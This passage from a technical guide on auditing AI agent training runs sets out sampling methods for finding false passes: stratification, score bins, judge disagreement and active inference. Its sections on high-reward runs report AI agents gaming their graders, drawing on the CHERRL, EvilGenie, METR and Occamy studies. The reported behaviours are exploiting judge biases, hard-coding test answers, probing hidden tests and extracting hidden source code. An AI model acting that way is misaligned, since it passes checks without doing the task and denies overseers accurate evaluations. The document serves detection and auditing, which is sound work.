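Length is a natural stratum because every run's record already includes it, and because judges may be much less accurate on long runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels. The analysis measured the sensitivity of three judges, meaning the share of successful runs that each judge passed. Sensitivity was 84%, 88% and 88% on the shortest third of trajectories, and 18%, 36% and 48% on the third that were longest or had been cut off.

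Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they note that it doesn't show length alone causes the drop, since long runs may also involve harder tasks or weaker agents. They have planned a test in which judges see the same trajectory in different renderings, but have not run it.

These figures concern good runs that the judge failed, but they matter for an audit of false passes because failing good runs raises the share of passes that are false. Suppose half the runs in each third are good and the judge passes 10% of the bad ones whatever their length. With a sensitivity of 84%, false passes make up 0.05 / (0.42 + 0.05), or 11%, of all passes. With the 18% sensitivity for long runs, they make up 0.05 / (0.09 + 0.05), or 36%. The 10% is invented, and the difference would be larger if judges were also more lenient on long runs.

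An auditor who combines judge scores with human labels has a further reason to treat long runs separately. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that reviewing a smaller share of the stratum where the judge is more reliable can cut the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%, compared with reviewing both strata at the same rate. That figure is for a case where the judge's scores explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and only 10% in the other.

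Review time also depends largely on length, which is a reason to sample long runs less often. If long runs take four times as long to read as short ones and verdicts vary equally in both groups, the cost-adjusted rule samples long runs at half the rate. It also makes sense to set the boundaries between short, medium and long within each task type. If research runs are nearly all long, dividing the whole pool into thirds by length would largely reproduce the division into task types.

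### Bins of judge score

Judge scores can also define strata. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later work on score strata builds on. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is the augmented weighting described earlier, with the judge's scores as the predictions and the same selection probability for every item. Fisch and colleagues make the correction separately in each stratum, then combine the estimates, weighted by stratum size.

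Separate corrections help when the judge's mistakes differ between strata. Suppose a judge is 10 points too generous in one half of the pool and 10 points too strict in the other. A single correction is close to zero on average, but it fluctuates with the number of labels that happen to fall in each half. Correcting each half separately removes that fluctuation.

Fisch and colleagues built the strata from the judge's own scores, dividing them into ten bins with equal numbers of items. For a judge with only a few possible verdicts, each verdict is a stratum. They proved that, with proportional quotas, the strata never make the estimate less precise in large samples, but this guarantee does not cover an audit with six false passes. On 2,727 machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings with their method gave about as precise an estimate as 600 ratings from a plain random sample.

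That doubling combines two gains, because the scores were used both to choose which summaries people rated and to calculate the estimate afterwards. An auditor would want to know whether the strata alone would have been enough, since they are much simpler to use.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, designed their study to separate the two. They took collections in which people had already judged every item, hid the human labels, and used each procedure to select a limited number to reveal. They repeated this thousands of times to measure how far each procedure's estimates tend to fall from the true average. One collection, AttributedQA, contains 19 question-answering systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions, with human judgments of whether the cited evidence supports each answer. The other three contain 648, 2,870 and 2,017 pairs of responses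 with human preferences. Every item had an automatic score, and in the main experiments each procedure could reveal human labels for a quarter of the items.

Liu and colleagues' reference procedure sorts the items by score, divides them into ten equal bins and selects items for human labeling from each bin in proportion to its size. It then averages the human labels within each bin and combines those averages, weighted by bin size. The scores are used only to form the bins, not to calculate the estimate. Even with labels for only 5% of the items, binning reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by 32% to 66% for the 19 question-answering systems, compared with the same number of labels without bins. For the response pairs, the reduction was 6% to 36%. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the scores among the items, so it came from the information in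 the scores.

Liu and colleagues then added a linear correction to see how much more the scores could contribute. If the labelled items in a bin happen to have higher scores than the bin as a whole, the correction lowers the bin's human average a little, by an amount that depends on a coefficient for that bin. Even the best possible fixed coefficients, calculated from the complete human labels that no real auditor has, reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%, which lowers the typical error by less than 3%. The correction adds little once items are binned by score, but without score bins, a correction fitted to the purchased labels cut the squared error for the response pairs by 5% to 38%.

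### Letting the judge's confidence set the quotas

Auditors can also use score bins to guess S before reviewing anything. The human verdict could go either way on an item that the judge gives a 0.5 chance of being acceptable, but it should almost always be positive at 0.99. If the scores are true probabilities, a bin with average score s has S = √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.50 at a score of 0.5 and 0.10 at 0.99. The Neyman formula then gives the uncertain bin five times as many reviews. Fisch and colleagues proposed a shortcut of this kind, and it narrowed their intervals somewhat further.

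Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut by changing only the quotas and keeping the strata, budget and estimate fixed. Compared with proportional quotas, the shortcut reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems and increased it for the other six. The error fell by 49.5% for a system called RTR-2. Within each of RTR-2's five lowest-scoring bins, people had given every answer the same verdict, so labels there were wasted. The shortcut moved them to bins where verdicts varied.

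For the system called Post + reranking, the error rose by 71.7%. The 100 answers in its top bin had scores close to 1, so the shortcut treated them as nearly certain successes and cut the bin's quota from 25 labels to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of those answers. The standard deviation of the human verdicts was 0.423, not far below the maximum of 0.5, so the bin needed more labels than most. By the formula for sampling without replacement, this cut multiplies the bin's contribution to the squared error by 6.3.

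The data are single responses, so it is uncertain how well the sizes of these gains and losses carry over to agent trajectories. Only 3% of runs in the worked pool are false passes, whereas people accepted 71% of the best question-answering system's answers, so verdicts there varied far more. However, the cause of the failure applies directly to agent trajectories. People rejected 23 of the 100 answers that the scorer rated most highly, and in an audit those would be false passes. A rule that gives confidently passed runs few reviews therefore leaves many of the runs that could be false passes unreviewed.

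Liu and colleagues also adjusted the confidence of the scores. More extreme scores raised the error in 26 of 27 test configurations, while more moderate scores lowered it in 20 and brought the quotas closer to proportional in 25. An auditor who wants unequal quotas can similarly move only part of the way from the proportional quota towards the one based on the judge's confidence.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) is more favourable to unequal quotas. It forms strata from a substitute model's uncertainty signal. Proportional quotas reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of that of random sampling, so the strata alone helped little. Quotas that approximated the Neyman rule reduced it to about 84%, close to what the true standard deviations would have given. The uncertainty signal located the variation in the verdicts well, while the scores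 for Post + reranking did not. An auditor with no earlier human labels on similar runs cannot tell whether their own scores will locate it.

Auditors can try to estimate S by using part of the budget for a pilot, then set the remaining quotas from that estimate. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of their labels for the pilot. When the final estimate averaged all the labels in each bin, these quotas did worse than the confidence-based ones for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging the two kinds of quota did better than the confidence-based quotas alone for 17 of the 19. But the ordinary 95% intervals around those estimates contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the pilot's results affected how much weight its own labels received.

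Simulations by Ameur and colleagues support the same conclusion. They learned audit rates from a pilot and compared the variance of the final estimate with the variance under the ideal allocation. With 20,000 episodes, the variance was 7.6% above the ideal, compared with 7.7% when every episode was audited at the same rate. It took 100,000 episodes to halve the gap to the ideal. A budget of 200 reviews is far too small for learning audit rates from a pilot to be worthwhile.

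Unequal quotas can also make comparisons between agents less reliable. In the AttributedQA experiments, confidence-based quotas reduced the error for most systems but increased it for six, including the best system, where it rose by 51%. With 250 labels per system, an evaluator using these quotas picked the best system in 97.2% of replays, compared with 99.1% using proportional quotas.

### Too many strata for the budget

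Task type, length and score are all useful, but combining them leaves few reviews in each stratum. Three task types with ten score bins each make 30 strata. If 200 reviews are divided proportionally, each coding bin gets 10, each customer-service bin gets 8 and each research bin gets 2. Adding three length bands would make 90 strata with an average of about two reviews each.

Having few labels per stratum reduces accuracy only slightly at first. Liu and colleagues split each of the four task groups in one collection into ten score bins, which made 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 of those strata received only two each. The mean squared error was 0.640 of its value without score bins, compared with 0.623 for five bins per group. On AttributedQA, 50 labels still left five for each of ten bins, and ten bins did better than five for every system. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with five to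 ten bins, and fewer for smaller budgets.

The width of the interval is a bigger problem than the estimate. To compute a standard error, the auditor must replace S in each stratum with the standard deviation among the reviewed runs. With two reviews this is a very poor guess, and when failures are rare it is usually zero. At a false-pass rate of 3%, ten reviews contain no false pass 74% of the time, and the stratum then adds nothing to the standard error, as if it were known to be clean. This also happens in large strata. In 61% of audits that follow the Neyman quotas above, the 49 customer-service reviews contain no false pass, so the 4,000 customer-service runs add nothing to the calculated standard error. For Post + reranking, with 100 labels and confidence-based quotas, Liu and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 85.5% of the time.

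Dividing trajectories into many strata can also leave too few labels in each one to learn from. In the 48-cell simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the cells with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures covered 21% of the target trajectories when there were 600 labels, and 80% when there were 4,800.

Choi and colleagues give an error bound that holds whatever the true rates are, but for 200 reviews with proportional quotas it is 9.6 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 3%. A simpler method for proportional quotas is to add up the false passes from all strata and compute the Clopper–Pearson interval as if the 200 reviews were one random sample. This interval is a little wider than it needs to be, because the quotas make the total vary slightly less than it would under random sampling. With unequal quotas, the auditor can't use this method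 and has to merge strata until each one is large enough to contain some false passes.

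## Oversampling the highest-reward trajectories

In Liu and colleagues' tests, confidence-based quotas gave few reviews to the highest-scoring answers. Auditors who oversample high-reward trajectories do the reverse because they expect the judge's largest mistakes to be among the highest-scoring runs.

### Why high rewards contain large errors

Suppose a run's reward is its true quality plus the judge's error. In an invented pool, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and both average zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 0.75, so the judge overrates as many runs as it underrates. The share of the reward's variance that comes from error is

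0.75² / (1² + 0.75²) = 0.36.

Multiplying this number by a reward gives the expected error at that reward. Runs with a reward of 2.5 have an average error of 0.36 × 2.5 = 0.9 and an average true quality of 1.6. The error averages zero over the whole pool but about 0.8 in the top tenth by reward. Selecting for high reward therefore also selects overrated runs, even when the judge has no bias.

An overrated run can still be acceptable, though. If the judge's pass mark and the lowest true quality a careful reviewer would accept are both zero, only 0.4% of runs with a reward of 2.5 are unacceptable, compared with 30% of runs with a reward of 0.5. If all errors were like this, false passes would cluster just above the pass mark, and the top of the ranking would be the worst place to look for them.

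The highest-reward runs are worth reviewing because an exploit can produce a much larger reward error than ordinary misjudgement. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs fool the judge and earn a reward of 3 whatever their quality. About 225 ordinary runs score above 2.5, so exploits make up 31% of the 325 runs above that score, against 1% of the pool. The worked pool is assumed to contain large errors of this kind, since 12% of its top 1,000 runs are false passes. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of error dominates can review a few dozen runs just above the pass mark and compare their false-pass rate with the rate among the highest-reward runs.

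### How training adds to the errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's error into random noise and bias. The agent learns nothing from noise, because the judge overrates the same behaviour one time and underrates it the next. Bias is a consistent preference for some feature, such as a particular word or a sentence of self-praise. Reinforcement learning makes that feature more common because it earns extra reward every time.

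The CHERRL environment was built to observe this. One language-model judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward when it found one planted feature. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained on the combined reward, while the rubric score was tracked separately as a measure of real quality. The experiment used single responses, not multi-step trajectories.

The model learned to exploit the planted feature in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. The combined reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, before training. It scored 47.4 after training without any bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

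Within each dataset, the model began exploiting a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. On medical questions, it began exploiting polite closing phrases at about step 68 and self-praise at about step 460. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of that point. An auditor who reads a sample only every few hundred steps may find the behaviour already well established.

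When the grader returns only pass or fail, a right answer and a wrong answer that it accepts earn the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Their simplest example has one question and three possible responses: a right answer, an accepted wrong answer and a rejected answer. If the agent gives the accepted wrong answer more often than the right one, training raises the odds of the wrong answer against the right one, and if less often, training lowers them. They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that every neural network behaves this way.

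They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint that had those two right but was wrong earlier in the sequence. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples, 30% of which were right and another 30% wrong but acceptable to the grader. After 20 rounds, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's test answers, but only 2.2% were right. The hint made the exploit unusually easy to find, so the collapse is probably more extreme than in ordinary training.

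### Drawing from the top band

The auditor ranks the runs within each task type, because a judge's scores aren't comparable across tasks. If a judge gives a typical research report 0.8 and a typical piece of code 0.5, research reports will fill the top of a pool-wide ranking even if the judge makes its worst mistakes on code. The top tenth of each type in the worked pool would be 500 coding runs, 400 customer-service runs and 100 research runs. If many runs tie at the maximum score, the auditor can break the ties at random or widen the band to include them all.

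The auditor should draw runs at random within the band, rather than read down the ranking from the first run, and record the selection probability so that the labels support an estimate for the whole band. If all 200 reviews go to the top 1,000 runs in the example pool, each of those runs has a 0.2 chance of selection. On average, reviewers find 24 false passes, against 6 in a random sample of 200 from the whole pool. Each one found counts as five, which gives an estimate of 120 in the band with a standard error of about 21. The auditor learns nothing about the 180 false passes outside the band, so estimating the pool's rate would require reviewing some runs there too.

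Exploits also tend to cluster by task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open model with 35 billion parameters, reports four confirmed cases of reward hacking in an audit of 4,352 trajectories. All four came from repeated attempts at the same task, and the developers blamed defects in the task data and the grading software. If a flaw in a task lets an agent get the maximum reward, every run that exploits it ranks near the top, and reviewers could review twenty trajectories that exploit the same defect.

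An auditor who mainly wants to discover new exploits can avoid this by randomly drawing tasks that have runs in the band, then randomly drawing one run from each. Each run's selection probability is still known, since it is the chance of drawing the task multiplied by the chance of drawing that run within it. When reviewers confirm an exploit, a program can search the remaining runs on that task for the same commands.

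The highest-reward trajectories especially need review if developers reuse them as training examples. *Occamy-1.0* warns that filtering by reward or pass rate can turn exploits into examples for the model to imitate, so its developers applied the same reward-hacking checks to this selection as they did during reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that are only pass or fail

A pass/fail grader gives every passing run the same reward, so the auditor needs another way to order them. One option is to order them by how likely the agent was to pass the task honestly. The table assumes that an agent hacks in 1% of its runs on every task and that a hack always passes.

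| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Share of passes that are hacks |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |

Passes on the hardest tasks are therefore the most suspicious, even if the agent hacks no more often there. If it hacks more when it is stuck, the difference is even larger. The auditor can estimate the chance of an honest pass from other agents or from earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The current checkpoint is a poor guide because an exploit it has learned to use often makes a hard task look easy. A sudden jump in a task's pass rate between checkpoints is a good reason to read the new passes.

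Tasks that nobody could pass honestly are the extreme case. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 programming problems in a folder that also contained most of the tests. In nine of the problems, either the grader accepted only one of several valid answers or some tests contradicted the problem statement. For some of these, the expected answer was so arbitrary that an agent could hardly pass without copying answers from the tests or changing the tests.

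OpenAI's Codex hard-coded test answers on 4 of the 9 flawed problems and 1 of the 145 others. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on 3 of the 9 and 3 of the 145, and Google's Gemini CLI on 2 of the 9 and none of the 145. Nine problems are very few, but all three agents hard-coded answers at a higher rate on the flawed ones. An auditor who knows of such tasks in the pool can review every pass on them.

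Unusually short solutions are another signal. *Occamy-1.0* compares runs and looks for high reward with little work, or for unusual tool use. An auditor can apply this by ranking the passing runs on each task by number of steps or lines of code and oversampling the shortest. Unusually long solutions are worth sampling too, because some exploits rely on complexity. For example, the agent that Froger and colleagues trained fooled its judge with increasingly complex messages.

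A few false passes on hard tasks can decide the result of a whole evaluation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions on one task to learn about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

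METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is the estimated time people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
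| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row. An auditor should therefore decide before the review whether a confirmed hack counts as a failure or is excluded. Even the lowest figure depends on detection, since an undetected cheating run still counts as a success.

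METR did not compare ways of choosing runs for review, so its result supports oversampling only indirectly. But the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the same runs account for the whole difference. With a limited budget, it makes sense to read every success on the longest tasks before sampling runs on easier tasks.

### Comparing with earlier checkpoints

The CHERRL experiments also tested how well automatic detectors could find the step where hacking began. The detectors received the prompts, responses, rubrics and combined rewards from the six runs in which the model had learned to hack, but not the planted feature or the separate rubric scores. The most accurate detector was a language-model agent that compared early and late checkpoints, guessed what the shortcut was, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down the step at which it spread. It also checked high-reward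 responses. Its errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs, compared with 198 to 420 for general-purpose coding agents given the same logs.

A simpler monitor read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step on its own. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs. When Wang and colleagues also gave it the reward, it missed the same three runs, and its total error on the other three rose from 217 to 300 steps.

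Three things weaken this evidence for oversampling high rewards. The simple monitor could see the rewards but did not use them to choose what to read, so its failure doesn't test the selection rule. The agent also processed about 16 times as much text, which may explain part of its advantage. Finally, the reference point for the start of hacking counted the planted feature only in responses with near-maximum reward, so the setup favored a detector that read those responses.

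The case for comparing checkpoints is stronger. One of the shortcuts was a closing phrase such as "feel free to ask", which looks like ordinary courtesy in a single response. It becomes suspicious if it is rare early in training and later appears in most high-scoring responses.

Wang and colleagues advise human auditors to look beyond the latest high-scoring outputs. They recommend identifying a possible shortcut, measuring how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading closely around the point where it starts to become more common. A convincing report would show that the behaviour was rare at first, rose sharply and kept earning reward afterwards. In one trial, an agent that compared little more than the first and last checkpoints placed the start of hacking at step 631 instead of 116.

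Wang and colleagues base this advice on four traces of automatic detectors and did not test it with human auditors. The successful traces involved visible wording or structure, and Wang and colleagues caution that subtler hacks may need closer comparison or human judgement.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the planted features. Five of them labelled 120 responses without seeing the reward or the training step, and all five gave the same label to 85. Weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than larger disagreements, averaged 0.87. But the labellers knew which shortcut to look for, and an auditor reading a new agent's trajectories usually doesn't.

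Comparing checkpoints takes many human reviews if people do all the counting. Suppose reviewers read 100 top-band runs from an early checkpoint and 100 from the latest, and find 4 and 12 false passes. The difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 3.8, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Having people identify the behaviour and confirm examples, then using a program or a language model to count it at every checkpoint, takes less human review.

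Xiaomi audited trajectories regularly throughout training because the agent might discover shortcuts that the earlier screening had missed. The developers used the findings to repair the training environments and restrict the agent's access.

### What a ranking by reward can't settle

A ranking can help auditors choose which trajectories to read, but it can't establish which of them are false passes. Moya and colleagues prove this for graders that return pass or fail. They compare two training runs with the same starting model, random choices and grader. Every accepted answer is right in one run, while some are wrong in the other. The grader gives identical rewards in both, so the model receives identical updates and produces identical answers at every step. The two records are therefore the same, so a monitor that reads only the record must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither.

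Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, the record doesn't guarantee that a monitor will label any particular one correctly. For any accepted answer the monitor labels, some assignment of right and wrong answers fits the whole record and makes the label wrong at least half the time.

The proof covers monitors that have only the training record and no other knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. Moya and colleagues point out that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the possibilities. For example, an auditor uses such knowledge when distrusting a three-line solution to a very hard problem. A human label also adds knowledge of the task, but more rewards from the same grader do not.

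In their experiment with digits, Moya and colleagues used labels to correct the training. When they labelled each accepted response with probability 1/4, regardless of its reward, 95.2% of the model's test answers were right, compared with 2.2% without labels and 97.2% with labels for every accepted response. Wrong answers were common from the start, so a random quarter of the responses contained many of them, but it would contain few examples of a rare exploit.

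The strongest runs also earn very high rewards without cheating. Of the 200 top-band reviews in the worked pool, 176 would be of acceptable work. If developers removed or penalised runs merely for having a very high reward, they would mostly be punishing good behaviour. A high reward should therefore affect only a run's chance of review, and developers should leave the reward unchanged until someone has read the run.

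Reading only the highest-reward trajectories also misses hacks that get low reward. In EvilGenie, two of the three Claude Code runs that hard-coded answers on ordinary problems failed even the tests the agent could see. Claude Code also wrote 30 solutions that relied on guesses about the tests, such as returning a fixed answer for all large inputs, and 24 of these failed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues conclude that a study meant to capture all reward hacking can't be limited to runs that passed. The same trick may succeed on a task with weaker tests, even though the failed runs are not false passes themselves.

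Finally, reviewing only the top band gives little information about the failure rate in the whole pool. With 24 false passes in 200 reviews, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the band is about 8% to 17%, or 80 to 170 false passes among its 1,000 runs. Since nobody has read any of the other 9,000 runs, these labels alone are consistent with a pool rate anywhere between 0.8% and 92%. The band's rate is still worth reporting if developers plan to train on those 1,000 runs and discard the rest.

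## Sampling where judges disagree

Reviewing runs where two judges disagree can uncover false passes that a ranking by reward leaves out. When one judge passes a run and another fails it, one of them is wrong, and a person can read the run to find out which. In the worked pool, 180 false passes are outside the top 1,000 runs by reward, and 100 of those are among the 1,000 runs on which two judges disagree.

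Only rewarded runs can be false passes, so a disagreement can reveal one only if the reward judge passed the run. Suppose the judges disagree on 1,000 runs, of which 100 are false passes and 400 are runs the reward judge failed. Leaving out those 400 would raise the share of false passes from 10% to 17%. An auditor would review the failed runs only to learn how often the reward judge fails good work.

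### Ways to measure disagreement

When more than two pass/fail judges review a run, they can disagree to different degrees. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, measure disagreement as the share of judge pairs whose verdicts differ. Five judges make ten pairs, so a 4–1 split scores 0.4 and a 3–2 split scores 0.6.

When judges give numerical scores, an auditor can look at how far the scores spread or at how uncertain their average is. Gao and colleagues compute the spread as the variance of the scores across judges, and the uncertainty as average × (1 − average). These measures can favour different runs:

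| Scores from three judges | Average | Uncertainty of the average | Variance across judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |

If three judges each score a run 0.5, uncertainty is as high as possible but there is no disagreement, so an auditor who looked only at disagreement would skip that run.

An auditor with only one judge can run it several times on each trajectory and see how often the verdict changes. That rate depends partly on the model's settings. On news summaries, Han and Kim found run-to-run disagreement of 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna and almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5, but they ran Haiku at temperature 0, which makes a model produce nearly the same output every time.

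It's better to keep the separate verdicts from repeated judge calls than to merge them into a majority vote. If a judge wrongly passes a run 70% of the time, the majority of three independent calls passes it 78% of the time. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting pushes the judge's accuracy on each trajectory further from 50%, in whichever direction it already leans. Repeated calls can therefore produce a consensus that looks confident but is wrong.

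One call is enough to measure a judge's uncertainty if the judge reports a probability p that the run is acceptable. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) measures it as 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is 0 for a certain verdict and 1 for an even chance. If human labels from earlier audits exist, Zrnic and Candès instead train a separate model to predict the size of the judge's error from features of the item. This is the only measure here that learns from human verdicts; the others compare judges only with each other or with themselves.

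### Turning disagreement into selection probabilities

Four steps lead from disagreement to a weighted random sample:

1. Run the judges on every trajectory in the pool and compute a disagreement score for each.
2. Set aside part of the budget as a floor, which gives every trajectory the same minimum chance of review.
3. Divide the rest of the budget in proportion to the disagreement scores and add it to the floor. If a probability comes out above 1, set it to 1 and share the surplus among the other trajectories.
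4. Draw, log and weight as in any uneven sample.

Suppose the auditor in the worked example uses half of the 200 reviews to give every run at least a 1% chance of being read. The other 100 reviews raise that chance by 10 percentage points for each of the 1,000 runs where the two judges disagree. For simplicity, assume the judges agree on all the other runs. Reviewers then read about 110 disagreements and 90 other runs, and they find about 13 false passes, compared with 6 in a random sample.

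However, the weighted estimate of the pool's failure rate has a standard error of 1.44 percentage points, compared with 1.21 for a random sample. Two thirds of the false passes are among the runs with a 1% chance of review, and each one that auditors find there counts as 100 in the estimate.

### Active statistical inference

The probabilities that turn up the most false passes are thus not the ones that estimate their rate best. Zrnic and Candès designed active statistical inference for estimation. It uses the augmented weighting described earlier, in which a model predicts every verdict and the reviewed items correct the predictions. Reviewers concentrate on items where the prediction is likely to be wrong, and the auditor relies on the prediction elsewhere. The variance of the estimate is

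(1 / N) × [V + average of (verdict − prediction)² × (1 / selection probability − 1)],

where N is the number of items, V is the variance of the human verdicts and the average runs over all items. V comes from the luck of which runs happened to enter the pool, and it drops out if the auditor only wants the rate in this pool. In the remaining term, an item with a perfect prediction adds nothing, however small its selection probability. An item with a bad prediction and a tiny selection probability adds a great deal.

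This variance is smallest when a run's selection probability is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. If a run has probability p of being a false pass and its prediction is p, this square root is √(p(1 − p)), which also determines Neyman quotas.

Suppose the auditor knew that 10% of the disagreements and 2.2% of the other runs in the worked pool were false passes, and used those rates as predictions. The best selection probabilities would be 3.7% for a disagreement and 1.8% for any other run, so reviewers would read about 37 disagreements and 163 other runs. The standard error would be 1.14 points, compared with 1.18 if the auditor used the same predictions but gave every run an equal chance of review. The audit would find about 7 false passes, only one more than a random sample. Disagreement between the judges is a useful clue in this pool, but for estimation it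 justifies only about doubling a run's chance of review.

Zrnic and Candès report much larger gains. In experiments on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, their method needed over 80% fewer labels than classical sampling in the best case. Classical sampling doesn't use a model's predictions, so part of that reduction comes from the predictions and would remain if every item were equally likely to be labeled.

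In the method's batch version, the auditor fixes all the probabilities before anyone reads a run. In the sequential version, the auditor goes through the pool one run at a time and refits the model as labels arrive, which helps when there are no earlier labels to start from.

### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

Active sampling works only if the scores indicate where the predictions are wrong, and disagreement between judges may not indicate this. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, three judges scored 10,000 items and people labelled about 2,000. With the same estimator throughout, sampling items by the variance across judges did markedly worse than uniform sampling. Sampling by the uncertainty of the average score did about as well as uniform sampling, and a rule learned from the human labels needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same interval width.

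The simulation's design explains the bad result. Human verdicts were nearly random for one fifth of the items, and the judges' scores gave almost no information about which ones. The judges disagreed mostly because of their own random noise, so the selection probabilities varied mostly with that noise and the weights became more erratic. Real judges may well disagree more often on runs that people also find hard, but an auditor can't assume that they do.

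In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), Li, Zrnic and Candès found the same weakness in real data. They used a Pew survey taken after the 2020 US election to estimate how many people approved of a candidate's political messaging. When they trained the predictive model on few respondents, active sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling. Effective sample size is the number of uniformly sampled labels that would give the same precision, so 200 active reviews with an effective size of 150 would waste 50.

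The damage comes from extreme probabilities. An overconfident model gives some items almost no chance of review although its predictions for them are wrong.

Accurate probabilities can also lead to poor sampling if the rule exaggerates the differences between them. Under the formula 2 × min(p, 1 − p), a disagreement in the worked pool is 4.5 times as likely to be reviewed as any other run, because its false-pass rate is 4.5 times as high. The best ratio is about 2. The formula allocates 67 reviews to the disagreements and gives a standard error of 1.19 points, no better than if every run had an equal chance of review.

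Li and colleagues move the probabilities part of the way back towards uniform. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how far, with 0 for pure active sampling and 1 for pure uniform sampling. One option is the ordinary average of the two probabilities. Another is the geometric blend,

active probability^(1 − ρ) × uniform probability^ρ,

rescaled to fit the budget. They recommend the geometric blend because it gave the largest effective sample sizes on the election survey. Halfway along it, a 4.5-fold difference in the chance of review shrinks to its square root, 2.1, which is almost exactly the best ratio for the worked pool. But the geometric blend raises very small probabilities less than the ordinary average does. Halfway between 0.05% and 2%, it gives about 0.3% where the average gives 1%, so a floor is still worth having.

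To choose ρ, they label a first batch of items, called the burn-in, fit a model of where the predictions go wrong, and pick the ρ with the smallest estimated variance. This fails if the same error model also set the active probabilities, because the calculation then always returns ρ = 0, which means full trust in the scores. They therefore assume the error estimates could be off by up to a certain amount, and choose the ρ with the smallest estimated variance in the worst case. The larger that amount, the closer the sampling comes to uniform.

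The robust method was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling on the election survey, US census data and three text-labelling tasks. In the text tasks, active sampling used GPT-4o's stated confidence, and overconfident scores often produced wide intervals. The guarantee that the robust method is never worse holds only as samples grow large, and Li and colleagues say the method is sensitive to the size of the allowance.

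The burn-in comes out of the same budget, so in a 200-review audit it, like a pilot, contains too few false passes to learn from. An auditor without earlier labels may do just as well with score bins and proportional quotas, which often matched the more elaborate methods in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### The judge's ignorance and the experts' disagreement

Human review can't settle every disagreement between judges. Two judges may split on a research report because neither could check a source that a reviewer can look up in five minutes, and one human label settles that. They may also split on a run like the search that reached the right name after eight wasted cycles. Careful people would disagree about that run too, so collecting more human labels wouldn't settle it.

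*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates epistemic uncertainty (the judge's ignorance) from aleatoric uncertainty (real disagreement among experts). Lail counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels. Suppose the judge predicts that half of all reviewers would accept a run, and that this counts as five labels. If nobody has reviewed the run yet, one acceptance moves the estimate from 50% to (2.5 + 1) / 6 = 58%. If ten reviewers have already split five to five, the estimate is also 50%, but one more acceptance moves it only to (7.5 + 1) / 16 = 53%.

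Both runs have the same total uncertainty, because a 50/50 forecast is equally uncertain whatever the reason for it. Almost all the uncertainty about the run with ten labels is disagreement among reviewers, while a label could still resolve a good deal of the uncertainty about the unreviewed run. Lail shows that total uncertainty is exactly the sum of these two components, so ranking runs by the total doesn't distinguish between them.

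Lail tested the difference on ChaosNLI, 3,113 pairs of short texts. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how the 100 labels would divide, and each pair started with 0 to 10 of its labels revealed. Lail then used each selection rule to choose a tenth of the pairs for expert labels, and measured how far the new labels reduced the gap between the estimated and actual division.

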